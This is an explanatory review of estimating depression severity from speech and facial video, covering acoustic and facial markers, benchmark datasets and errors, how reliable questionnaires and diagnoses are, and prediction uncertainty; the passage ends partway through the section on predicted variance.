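# Estimating depression severity from audio and video: uncertainty, recording conditions and clinical validity

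## From a recording to a depression score

Automatic depression severity estimation uses software to predict a person's score on a depression questionnaire from how they speak and how their face moves. The input is an audio recording, a video recording or both. The output is a severity score, a single number on the questionnaire's scale, whereas many related systems only classify the person as "depressed" or "not depressed".

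The main public datasets use one of two self-report questionnaires. The PHQ-8 (the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire) asks how often over the past two weeks the person has had symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Each item scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 24, and a total of 10 or more conventionally counts as a positive screen. The BDI-II (Beck Depression Inventory, second edition) has 21 items and a total from 0 to 63. Researchers use the questionnaire total as the reference standard against which they judge the software's output, although the total has measurement error of its own.

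Researchers want to use depression scores from recordings for screening and monitoring. Screening means assessing many people once to find those who may need a full clinical assessment. Monitoring means assessing the same person repeatedly, for instance during treatment. As motives for both uses, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, cite the time interviews take from clinicians and the need for patients in long-term care to repeat interviews or questionnaires at every follow-up. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, point to the gaps between clinic visits, when symptoms can return and grow into a full episode before anyone notices. Screening requires scores that distinguish between people, while monitoring requires that a change in one person's score reflect a real change in that person.

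### Vocal and facial signs

Psychiatrists described depressed speech long before they could measure it. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) quotes an early account in which "patients speak in a low voice, slowly, hesitatingly, monotonously". Measurement began in the early 1930s, when the German psychiatrist Zwirner built a device to track the fundamental frequency of depressed patients' voices, the rate of vocal fold vibration that listeners hear as pitch (Stepanov, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017, *Depression Severity Estimation from Multiple Modalities*).

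Modern studies broadly agree with the old description. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026), in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression. The usual findings were slower speech, longer or more frequent pauses, a quieter voice, flatter intonation, less speech overall, and lower or less varied pitch. Pitch was measured most often (47 studies), followed by loudness (38), pauses (27) and speech rate (19). These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and the review neither pooled effect sizes nor graded the studies for quality.

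The evidence is weaker for jitter and shimmer, two kinds of irregularity between successive vocal-fold vibrations. Jitter is irregularity in their timing and makes a voice sound shaky, while shimmer is irregularity in their loudness and makes it sound hoarse. Menne and colleagues compared 64 depressed patients with 71 healthy people at two German clinics. Pause and utterance lengths were associated with diagnosis and severity at both clinics, but jitter and shimmer gave inconsistent results, probably because the clinics recorded under different conditions.

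When studies are pooled, depressed and comparison speakers differ little in average pitch. In *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues (2026) found 17 eligible studies, but only six gave pitch figures for both groups that could be combined. Depressed speakers' voices were 1.82 Hz lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The difference between the sexes is much larger. In a Portuguese study in the review, women with few depressive symptoms averaged 191.6 Hz and men with few symptoms 124.9 Hz. Women with more symptoms spoke about 10 Hz lower than the other women in that study, whereas men with more symptoms spoke about 27 Hz higher than the other men. Averaging over both sexes would hide such a pattern, and only three of the six studies reported the sexes separately.

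Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues still describe pitch as a promising route to early detection, which is more than their figures support. They could not pool results on pauses, loudness or the variability of pitch, so their null result is not evidence against those signs. They rated eight of the underlying studies weak, eight moderate and one strong, and most of the studies took place in laboratories. In *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, a review of 132 studies, Lee, Kang and Lee (2026) could pool results on sleep, physical activity and heart rate but not on speech, because studies reported speech too unevenly or in too little detail. Slow speech and long pauses have repeatedly been linked to depression, but neither team could estimate the strength of that link from pooled results.

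Most researchers describe facial expressions using the Facial Action Coding System, which divides them into small visible movements called action units, each with a number. Action unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips up, as in a smile. Unit 14 tightens them into a dimple, and unit 15 pulls them down. In the study *Nonverbal Social Withdrawal in Depression*, researchers filmed depressed patients in a series of clinical interviews during treatment. When symptoms were severe, patients showed less of units 12 and 15, more of unit 14, and smaller, slower head movements. Manual and automatic coding gave much the same result. The drop in unit 15 may surprise laypeople, who might expect to see more downturned mouths when symptoms are severe. The researchers class units 12 and 15 as affiliative, meaning that they invite contact, and interpret the pattern as withdrawal from other people.

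Other facial findings are harder to reconcile. *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony* reports on people with melancholic and non-melancholic depression watching a film of a stand-up comedian. The melancholic group showed weaker movement in six action units involved in smiling, including unit 14, which had increased with severity in the interviews. The two studies involved different groups and situations, and a dimple may accompany contempt in a conversation and amusement during a comedy film. Song and colleagues describe a similar conflict over negative expressions, which some studies find more often in depressed people and others less often. The systematic review *Non-verbal behaviours as predictors for treatment response* found only one discrete facial change that recurred as depressed patients improved. This was more smiling or mouth movement, and it appeared in just 4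 of 18 studies.

A general reduction in facial and head movement does recur across studies. The paper *Digital assessment of nonverbal behaviors forecasts first onset of depression* cites automatic analyses that found less smiling, weaker movement around the mouth and eyelids, and slower head movement. In *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a synthesis of 24 reviews, Močnik, Rehberger and colleagues (2025) list reduced facial expressivity among the signs of depression, but only five of those reviews covered facial expressions, while ten covered speech.

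### The pipeline

No single sign is strong enough to yield a score, so systems measure dozens of them and use a statistical model to find the combination that best predicts the questionnaire total. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, *EviDep*, on all four of the field's main datasets. It also outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty.

The software first uses a voice activity detector to separate speech from silence and background noise. If the recording is a conversation, speaker diarization then identifies who is talking when, so that the interviewer's voice is not counted as the patient's. Tang and colleagues applied diarization to 275 interviews, and it removed between 0 and 37 per cent of the turns in each transcript.

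The software then cuts the speech into short overlapping frames and measures each one. Stepanov and colleagues used 25-millisecond frames, about 100 per second. The measurements include pitch, loudness, jitter, shimmer and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which compactly describe how the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies. Free programs such as openSMILE compute standard sets of these measurements, including the commonly used eGeMAPS. EviDep represents each frame as 50 numbers: 23 eGeMAPS measurements, 13 MFCCs, 13 values for how fast the MFCCs are changing, and a frame index.

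Many newer systems replace some or all of these hand-designed features with learned embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers from inside a neural network trained on a large body of other data. It can capture patterns that nobody thought to define, but its individual numbers have no plain meaning. MFCCs are also somewhat hard to interpret. Uy and colleagues found no consistent direction of change in them across studies of depression.

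Video goes through a similar process. For each frame, a face tracker such as OpenFace estimates which way the head points (head pose), where the eyes look (gaze) and how strongly each action unit is active. EviDep uses 49 such numbers per frame for its interview datasets. For the other two datasets, Liu and colleagues had access to the images, so they took a network already trained on a large collection of faces, trained it further on the depression videos, and used its 128-number embedding instead. Stepanov and colleagues took 68 three-dimensional points on the face, removed differences in position and size, and computed the distance between every pair of points, giving 2,278 distances.

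A sixteen-minute interview at 100 audio frames per second produces a table of about 96,000 rows, with only one questionnaire score for all of them. Pooling over time condenses the table so that a model can relate it to that score. The classic method is to summarise each feature with statistics such as its range, spread and skew. Stepanov and colleagues computed 24 statistics for each acoustic measurement, which gave 1,440 numbers per person for a training set of only 107 people. With so many numbers and so few people, a model easily fits chance patterns. Their average error on the development data was larger with all 1,440 numbers (5.40 points) than with the 864 spectral ones alone (4.96).

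Neural networks pool differently, by processing the frames in order and condensing the sequence into one short vector. Because the order is used, a slow drift and a brief change of expression can both affect the result. EviDep does this on segments of 1,000 frames. For a new recording, it averages the outputs from ten evenly spaced segments.

The model must also combine the audio and video streams. Early fusion joins the two sets of features before the model makes a prediction. Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each stream and combines the predictions, for example by averaging. Cross-attention lies between these: as the network processes one stream, it uses the other to decide how much weight to give each part. This could help because a hesitant voice may mean something different with a smile than without one, but the gain can be small. When Tang and colleagues replaced cross-attention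 with a simpler component of the same size, accuracy changed by less than it did between repeated training runs of the same model.

The last step is regression, which turns the pooled features into a score. Stepanov and colleagues used support vector regression for their acoustic features. This method predates the deep learning era and fits a smooth function to the training examples while ignoring small errors. In a neural network, the final layer performs this regression. Tang and colleagues have their model predict all eight PHQ-8 answers and add them up, which is how the questionnaire is scored. Whatever the method, the developers adjust the model until its outputs are close to the recorded scores in a training set, then measure its error on a separate test set.

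### Four benchmarks and what people did in them

Nearly all published comparisons rest on four datasets, which came into wide use through the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a series of research competitions.

AVEC 2013 contains 150 video clips of 82 people aged 18 to 63, who speak German while doing set tasks at a computer, such as reading a text aloud or improvising an answer. Each clip has a BDI-II score. Clips of the same person share a face, a voice and often much of a life situation, so the dataset is far less varied than 150 clips of different people would be.

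AVEC 2014 also has 150 recordings of German speech with BDI-II scores, but the recordings are shorter. Each has two parts. The person reads the fable "The North Wind and the Sun" aloud in one part and speaks freely in the other. The parts last from six seconds to a little over four minutes.

DAIC-WOZ, part of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, contains interviews in which Ellie, a virtual character on a screen, questioned 189 participants in English. The interviews last about 16 minutes each, or roughly 50 hours in total. The reference standard is the PHQ-8. To protect participants, the distributors release facial measurements instead of the video.

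E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ to 275 interviews with American adults, some of them military veterans, again with PHQ-8 scores. The official split has 163 interviews for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. In the test set, Tang and colleagues counted 21 people at or above the screening threshold of 10, but only two severe cases, with scores of 20 or more.

Recordings range from tightly controlled to uncontrolled, and these datasets are towards the controlled end. The AVEC tasks were the most controlled, because the organisers decided what people did and, in the reading tasks, every word they said. The DAIC interviews were less controlled because participants chose their own words, but they were still answering a virtual interviewer in a session arranged for research. Researchers have less control over recordings that people make by phone in their daily lives. *Exploring biases related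 to the use of large language models* describes RADAR-MDD, a remote monitoring study in London, Barcelona and the Netherlands. Its participants filled in the PHQ-8 and spoke about a topic the researchers had chosen, which was something they were looking forward to in the next seven days. Passive capture, in which a device picks up speech during ordinary activity, is the least controlled. One study of bipolar disorder analysed people's routine phone calls over an average of 208 days.

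In an unconstrained setting, such as a phone call at home, nobody controls the device, the room, the task or the person's behaviour. None of the four benchmarks is unconstrained, since all of them fix at least the task. Speech recorded in a constrained setting can still count as natural. Uy and colleagues class a semi-structured interview as "naturalistic" even if researchers set it up, so a DAIC interview could count. Of their 68 studies, 54 used controlled speech tasks, 16 used naturalistic speech and only 3 used passive capture, with some using more than one kind.

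The imbalance exists partly because researchers can obtain a trustworthy score more easily when they control the recording. Song and colleagues describe the depression labels as rigorous in all the audio-visual datasets they list except D-vlog, a collection of video blogs, which is also the only one that did not use set tasks or interviews.

### Measuring the error

Two figures summarise how far a system's estimates fall from the recorded scores. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between them, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared distance. If yᵢ is the recorded score of person i, ŷᵢ the estimate and N the number of people, then:

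MAE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]

Suppose a system assesses five people on the PHQ-8:

| Person | Recorded score | Estimate | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 14 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 20 | 12 | 8 | 64 |

The distances add up to 15, so the MAE is 15 ÷ 5 = 3.0 points. The squared distances add up to 79, so the RMSE is the square root of 79 ÷ 5, or about 4.0. If every estimate had been wrong by exactly 3 points, both figures would be 3.0. The RMSE is higher here mostly because of person E, since squaring gives large errors extra weight. The invented estimates also lean towards the middle of the scale, as real ones do. Tang and colleagues' system overestimated scores of 0 to 4 by 2.4 points on average and underestimated scores of 10 to 19 by about as much.

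Both figures need a baseline for comparison. The five recorded scores average 10, and a system that ignored the recordings and always answered 10 would have an MAE of 5.6 and an RMSE of 6.4. On real data from the DAIC-WOZ development set, Stepanov and colleagues report similar values for always guessing the mean, with an MAE of 5.50 and an RMSE of 6.57.

The table gives leading results from 2026.

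| Dataset | Scale | Input | Source | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVEC 2013 | BDI-II, 0–63 | Audio and video | Liu and colleagues | 4.91 | 6.54 |
| AVEC 2014 | BDI-II, 0–63 | Audio and video | Liu and colleagues | 5.02 | 6.80 |
| DAIC-WOZ | PHQ-8, 0–24 | Audio and video | Liu and colleagues | 3.73 | 4.39 |
| E-DAIC | PHQ-8, 0–24 | Audio and video | Liu and colleagues | 3.72 | 4.60 |
| E-DAIC | PHQ-8, 0–24 | Audio, video and transcript | Tang and colleagues | 3.30 | 4.13 |

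In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, other systems had lower errors than EviDep on some measures. Another 2026 system reached a slightly lower MAE on DAIC-WOZ, 3.68, and five systems had a lower RMSE on AVEC 2014, the lowest being 6.16 for a system from 2023. Errors on the two datasets are not directly comparable because their questionnaires have different ranges. Five points is about 8 per cent of the range of the BDI-II, used in AVEC 2014, while 3.7 points is about 15 per cent of the range of the PHQ-8, used in DAIC-WOZ.

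The result in the last row of the table depends more on what people said than on how they said it. With the transcript alone, Tang and colleagues' system had an MAE of 3.36, almost as low as with all three inputs. With audio alone or video alone, its MAE was about 5.4, no better than guessing near the mean. Other groups have had better results from the voice; the audio-only system in *MA-DLE* (2026) reached 4.68 on the same dataset. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy that single-stream models can show on E-DAIC to a technical mistake that lets a model infer the length of the interview. They also acknowledge that their own acoustic and facial features, averaged over each utterance, may have been too coarse to capture signs of depression.

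## What the questionnaire score measures and how much error it carries

The systems in the previous section are trained to predict a person's total score on a questionnaire. Whether an error of 3.7 points is large depends on what that score measures and how much it would change if the same person answered again.

Researchers in this field use the word "depression" for four different things. Symptoms are what the person experiences or does, such as feeling low, sleeping badly or moving slowly. A questionnaire total is the sum of the person's own answers about those symptoms. A clinician's rating is the sum of an interviewer's judgements about them. A diagnosis is a yes-or-no decision about whether the symptoms meet a fixed set of criteria and nothing else explains them better.

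The best-known clinician-rated depression scales are the Hamilton scale and the MADRS (Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale). *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* describes the 17-item Hamilton scale, with items scored up to 2 or 4 and a total from 0 to 52. The MADRS has ten items scored from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 60. Both scales include signs that a camera or microphone can also record. The Hamilton scale has an item for slowed thought and speech, and the MADRS item "apparent sadness" covers the patient's voice, face and posture. Estimating a MADRS score from video therefore partly repeats an observation the rater has already made. The PHQ-8 has only one item of this kind, on moving or speaking so slowly that other people could have noticed, or being unusually restless, and it contributes at most 3 of the 24 points.

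Clinicians in the United States diagnose depression with the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause distress or impairment, and the clinician must rule out other explanations such as drugs or physical illness. The PHQ-9's nine items match the nine symptoms, but the total score cannot be used to determine what caused them.

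### Bands and cut-offs

The PHQ-9 adds to the PHQ-8 an item on thoughts of death or self-harm, which raises the maximum from 24 to 27. Where both versions ask about frequency, each BDI-II item offers statements of increasing intensity, scored from 0 to 3. Clinicians conventionally divide the totals into bands:

| Scale | Minimal | Mild | Moderate | Moderately severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
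| PHQ-8 | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–14 | 15–19 | 20–24 |
| PHQ-9 | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–14 | 15–19 | 20–27 |
| BDI-II | 0–13 | 14–19 | 20–28 | – | 29–63 |

Researchers have tested the PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 extensively against diagnostic interviews. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* describes the largest pooled database, which holds 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 (10 per cent) had major depression. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports that, against semi-structured interviews, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 0.85 (the share of people with the diagnosis who screen positive) and a specificity of 0.85 (the share of people without it who screen negative).

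Even with those figures, most people who screen positive would not have the diagnosis. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have major depression, the questionnaire would flag 85 and miss 15. It would also flag 135 of the other 900, so only 39 per cent of the people flagged would have major depression. Software that reproduced every PHQ-9 total exactly would misclassify the same people.

The questionnaire's measured accuracy also depends on the type of interview it is checked against. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in the symposium volume *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, liken a semi-structured interview to a guided conversation in which a clinician can ask further questions and use judgement. In a fully structured interview, a lay interviewer reads every question verbatim, which may make the result more repeatable but less valid. The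 sensitivity of the same cut-off falls to between 0.67 and 0.75 against fully structured interviews, according to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*. The best cut-off also changes, to 8 for fully structured interviews in a pooled analysis cited by *Optimal cut-offs of depression screening tools during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

Individual studies have found best cut-offs ranging from 3 to 18. Much of that spread is probably chance, because the median study in the database had only 28 people with major depression. Picking the cut-off that works best in a small sample also exaggerates its accuracy. *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2), Patient Health Questionnaire-8* pooled individual patients' data at every possible score to avoid this problem. Some of the variation may be real, however. In primary care in Botswana,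 *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* found that a cut-off of 10 identified 68.6 per cent of cases, well below the pooled figure.

### The standard error of measurement

A person who answers the same questionnaire twice in a week will often get two different totals. Psychometricians treat a recorded score as the sum of a true score and a random error. The "true" score is the average the person would get over many repetitions, and it may still be a poor measure of depression.

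If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the recorded scores. Reliability, r, is the share of that variance that comes from true differences between people. The remaining share, 1 − r, is error, so the variance of the errors is SD² × (1 − r). Its square root is the standard error of measurement (SEM):

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), who developed the PHQ-9, had patients answer it in the clinic and again by telephone within 48 hours. The two totals correlated at 0.84. Cronbach's alpha also estimates reliability, by measuring how consistently the items vary together on one occasion. *The validity of the patient health Questionnaire-9 to screen for depression* reports an alpha of 0.83 in diabetes clinics in Malawi. The PHQ-8 lacks only one of the nine items, so its reliability should be close to these figures.

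The standard deviation for the benchmarks comes from a result in the previous section. If a system gives everyone the mean score, each of its errors is that person's distance from the mean. The root mean square of those distances is, by definition, the standard deviation. Stepanov and colleagues reported an RMSE of 6.57 for guessing the mean on the DAIC-WOZ development set, so the standard deviation there was about 6.57 points. With a reliability of 0.83:

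SEM = 6.57 × √(1 − 0.83) = 6.57 × 0.412 ≈ 2.7 points

The retest reliability of 0.84 gives a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 2.6 points. This estimate is rough because it takes reliability from one group and the spread of scores from another, and reliability tends to be higher in groups whose scores vary more. As a check, people with major depression in the pooled PHQ-9 database averaged 13 points (SD 6), and the others averaged 4 (SD 4). Combining the groups in their actual proportions gives an overall SD of about 5.0 and an SEM of about 2.1.

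An SEM of 2.7 is large relative to bands five points wide. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of people with a true score of 12, the middle of the moderate band, would score in a different band. Roughly one in six of them would score below 10 and screen negative.

Error also makes changes in score harder to interpret. Löwe and colleagues (2004) proposed five points as the smallest clinically important change for an individual on the PHQ-9, because it is about two SEMs. But the difference between two scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is √2 × 2.7, or 3.8 points. Among people whose true score had not changed, about one in five would still show a change of five points or more, or about one in eleven with the smaller SEM of 2.1. The threshold works better for judging the average change in a group, which has much less error, than for deciding whether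 one patient has improved.

### Where the benchmark errors fall

The spread of the scores and the SEM provide two marks against which to judge a system's error. The spread is the error of always guessing the mean. At the other end, even a system that knew everyone's true score would miss the recorded scores by the SEM. For the DAIC-WOZ the figures are roughly as follows, with the last two rows calculated on the assumption of normal errors:

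| Source of the estimate | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| The mean score for everyone | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| EviDep, from voice and face | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| The same person's answers on a second occasion | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| The person's true score | 2.2 | 2.7 |

EviDep's error is a little over halfway from the first mark to the last, and surprisingly close to that of a second questionnaire. But a second questionnaire would err randomly in either direction, whereas systems like EviDep tend to estimate scores too close to the middle. This tendency keeps the average error low, but it is most harmful for severely depressed people, whom a clinic most needs to find. The comparison is also rough, because the guess-the-mean figures come from the development set and EviDep's may come from a different group of participants.

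Error in the questionnaire score does not set an absolute lower limit on a system's prediction error. Someone who slept badly may give gloomier answers that day and also sound more tired, so a recording from the same day can help predict part of the error in the score. A system that used this information would match the recorded totals more closely without estimating the person's usual state any better.

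The RMSE from always guessing the mean equals the sample's standard deviation, so it varies with the population. In a group like the pooled PHQ-9 database, it would be about 5.0 instead of 6.6, and EviDep's RMSE of 4.6 on E-DAIC would be barely better. Readers therefore need the standard deviation of a study's own sample to judge its reported error.

### Equal totals, different symptoms

Even a total with no random error could hide large differences between people. Consider two invented sets of answers to the PHQ-8:

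| Item | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 3 | 0 |
| Low mood | 3 | 0 |
| Sleep problems | 0 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 3 |
| Appetite problems | 0 | 3 |
| Low self-worth | 2 | 0 |
| Poor concentration | 2 | 0 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both people screen positive with moderate symptoms, but tiredness is the only symptom they share. Person A has five symptoms on more than half the days, including both core ones, and may well have major depression. Person B has neither core symptom, so cannot meet the criteria on these answers. An overactive thyroid could produce much the same symptoms as Person B's.

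These two people are difficult cases for a system that works from voice and face. Person B may speak noticeably slowly or noticeably fast, since the last item covers both. Person A may speak at a normal pace about feeling worthless. The training data still label all these recordings 12, so the model has to learn something they have in common.

In *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, Fried and Nesse (2015) argue that adding up symptoms treats them as interchangeable, even though they differ in their risk factors, their biology and how much they impair people's lives. The total can therefore hide a real link between one symptom and one cause. In a companion paper on 3,703 depressed outpatients in the American STAR*D trial, they counted 1,030 different combinations of symptoms, the most common of which described only 1.8 per cent of the patients.

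The dispute is partly about whether all the items reflect a single underlying severity. *HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) summarises the statistical work on this for the PHQ-9. Some analyses fit one general factor, others separate bodily symptoms from emotional and cognitive ones, and one finds four groups of symptoms. The best-fitting structure varies with the population and the modelling assumptions.

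Clinicians use total scores to decide whom to assess further and whether a treatment is working, and neither purpose requires every patient to have the same symptoms. A fall from 18 to 8 almost always means that a patient has fewer symptoms or has them less often. The US National Quality Forum recommends the PHQ-9 as a clinical outcome measure. Totals also separate groups well, with averages of 13 and 4 in the pooled database.

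This defence is convincing for follow-up, but less so for training software. A clinician who sees a questionnaire total of 12 can check the eight answers behind it, but a system that outputs only the total provides no answers to check. Tang and colleagues and Chen and Peng keep the profile visible by predicting the eight answers separately, though some symptoms, such as poor appetite, may not show in a person's voice or face.

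The PHQ-8 total is also not specific to depression. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between participants' PHQ-8 totals and the severity of their post-traumatic stress symptoms in the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. That is as high as the correlation between two administrations of the PHQ-9. A low error on this dataset therefore cannot show whether a system has learned signs of depression or of distress more generally.

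### How well diagnoses agree

A diagnosis might seem a firmer reference standard than a questionnaire, but clinicians also disagree with each other. Researchers usually measure their agreement with kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If P is the observed share of patients on whom two clinicians agree and C is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

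Kintsugi's 2025 slide deck *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health* gives a kappa of 0.28 for major depression on the SCID-5, the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5. The company's software detected signs of depression in about 20 seconds of speech, and its main study compared the software's results with the SCID-5. The slide uses the kappa to argue that even a model "perfect to the SCID-5" would show a lower bound of 75 per cent for sensitivity and specificity, but it gives no source for the kappa.

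The number matches the main result for depression in the DSM-5 field trials, in which the American Psychiatric Association tested how reliably clinicians could apply its new criteria. The trials did not use the SCID-5, which came into use after they ended in October 2011. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) explains that two clinicians interviewed each patient independently, between four hours and two weeks apart. The 279 clinicians had only the kind of training that any clinician could get once the manual was published. They conducted their usual interviews and then filled in a computerised checklist of the criteria.

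*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the kappa of 0.28 for major depression in adults, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.35. Results at the four sites ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA. The criteria for major depression had not changed from the previous edition, so new criteria cannot explain the low figure. The report points to how much patients who meet the criteria differ from one another, and to the other disorders that many of them have. For example, one clinician might diagnose a patient with depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress disorder. The two would agree on post-traumatic stress disorder and disagree on the other three diagnoses.

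The SCID-5 is more reliable, although how much more depends on how reliability is tested. *Adaptation and Reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5-Disorders* (Elbir, Alp Topbaş and colleagues, 2019) reports a kappa of 0.89 for major depression when two psychiatrists sat in on the same interview with each of 185 patients in Turkey. This design inflates agreement because both psychiatrists hear the same answers. It leaves out the variation in how a patient presents from one day to the next, as Psychiatric News explained when it described the field trials.

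Separate interviews are the fairer comparison, but their results conflict. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites retest evidence for the SCID-5 with a kappa of at least 0.75 for major depression. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* found 0.77 for a different standardised interview, repeated after about nine days, but it had only 60 participants and counted depression at any time in their lives. In *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders*, Shabani, Masoumian and colleagues (2021) repeated the SCID-5 after seven to ten days in 113 patients in Tehran, and agreement on depressive disorders was only 0.40. They used the phi coefficient, which equals kappa when both interviews produce the same number of diagnoses. Agreement between two raters of the same interview in that study was 0.95,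 so most of the disagreement came from repeating the interview.

To see what these values mean in practice, suppose that two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 per cent of a clinic's patients, and treat the first clinician's diagnosis as the reference standard:

| Kappa | Patients on whom they agree | Second clinician's sensitivity | Second clinician's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (usual interviews) | 70% | 50% | 78% |
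| 0.40 (SCID-5 retest, Tehran) | 75% | 58% | 82% |
| 0.75 (SCID-5 retest, other evidence) | 90% | 83% | 93% |

At a kappa of 0.28, a practising clinician would appear to miss half the cases, whereas at 0.75, errors in the reference standard could explain much less of a tool's poor results. Kintsugi's slide therefore probably overstates how unreliable the SCID-5 is, though the Tehran result means a serious problem is still possible. Software that always gave the correct diagnosis would score somewhat higher than the second clinician, because only the reference would contain mistakes.

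Clinicians can disagree on a diagnosis because they collect different information or because they interpret the same information differently. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) removed differences in collection by giving 1,038 doctors in 19 countries the same written cases. Agreement over all nine cases was still 0.48 on a scale comparable to kappa, but 88 per cent chose a depressive disorder for the one depression case. Disagreement about depression may therefore come less from difficulty recognising a clear case than from what patients report on a given day and how clinicians deal with overlapping disorders.

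### Consequences for accuracy and intervals

Random error in the questionnaire scores makes a system look less accurate than it is. If the system's errors are uncorrelated with the questionnaire's, their mean squared errors add. EviDep's RMSE of 4.4 on DAIC-WOZ would then combine 2.7 points of questionnaire error with about 3.5 points of error in estimating true scores.

Systematic error in questionnaire scores can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose one group of people plays down low mood on questionnaires. Software trained on their scores will learn to give that group estimates that are too low, and a test against the same questionnaire will count those estimates as correct. Training on more data of the same kind would only make the software reproduce the bias more precisely. Researchers need a different kind of measurement to detect the bias, such as a clinical interview,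 even though interview ratings can disagree.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the person's recorded score with a stated probability, and questionnaire error also limits how narrow it can be. With an SEM of 2.7 and normal errors, even a system that predicted the true score exactly would need a margin of 5.3 points on either side to contain 95 per cent of recorded scores. That range covers almost 11 of the PHQ-8's 24 points and can stretch from mild to moderately severe symptoms. Near zero the interval could be narrower, because totals cannot be negative. With EviDep's RMSE, the margin would be about 8.6 points. Developers could instead aim for a narrower interval around the true score, but they could not directly check how often it contained that score, because no dataset records true scores.

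## Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty in the model

A margin calculated from a system's average error, such as the 8.6 points for EviDep in the previous section, is the same for every person, but some recordings allow a much better estimate than others. Some systems therefore output a measure of uncertainty with each score, and several split it into two parts by source.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, if someone records with the phone under a cushion, the muffled sound hides short pauses and flattens the voice, so the recording is consistent with a wide range of PHQ-8 scores. Training the model on more people would not reduce this uncertainty, because the recording would still lack those details.

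Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Suppose a recording is clear, but the speaker is 80 and talks slowly, and everyone in the training data was under 65. The slow speech could be a sign of depression or just of age, and the training data give no basis for telling which. Training on recordings of other people in their eighties, with their depression scores, would reduce this uncertainty.

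*COLD Fusion* (Tellamekala, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction in emotion recognition, where a mask partly covering a face causes aleatoric uncertainty and a shortage of happy faces in the training data causes epistemic uncertainty.

The questionnaire adds aleatoric uncertainty even when the recording is perfect. A standard error of measurement of 2.7 points corresponds to a variance of about 7, and most of that variance would remain no matter how many people the developers recruited.

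The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. A better microphone would have prevented the muffling, so the uncertainty from muffling is irreducible only for someone who has to work with the existing recording. If the training data contained no muffled recordings, the first case would also involve epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty can grow as training data is added, so it is also too simple to define it as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes simulations in which it grew as the training set gained examples of the same kind. In one simulation, it rose until there were about 12 examples and then fell. The first examples pushed two candidate explanations towards different predictions for the new case, and only later examples showed which explanation was right. When examples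 of that kind could never show which was right, the uncertainty kept rising. More recordings of people under 65 could similarly increase the uncertainty of the estimate for the 80-year-old.

### Predicted variance and ensembles

Most methods treat the recorded score y as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², both of which are uncertain. The total variance of y is then a sum of two terms:

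Var(y) = E[σ²] + Var(μ)

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the expected noise around the mean. The second, the epistemic part, is the uncertainty about the mean itself.

Predicted variance covers only the first term. The network has two outputs for each recording, μ and σ², and developers train it to minimise this loss:

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

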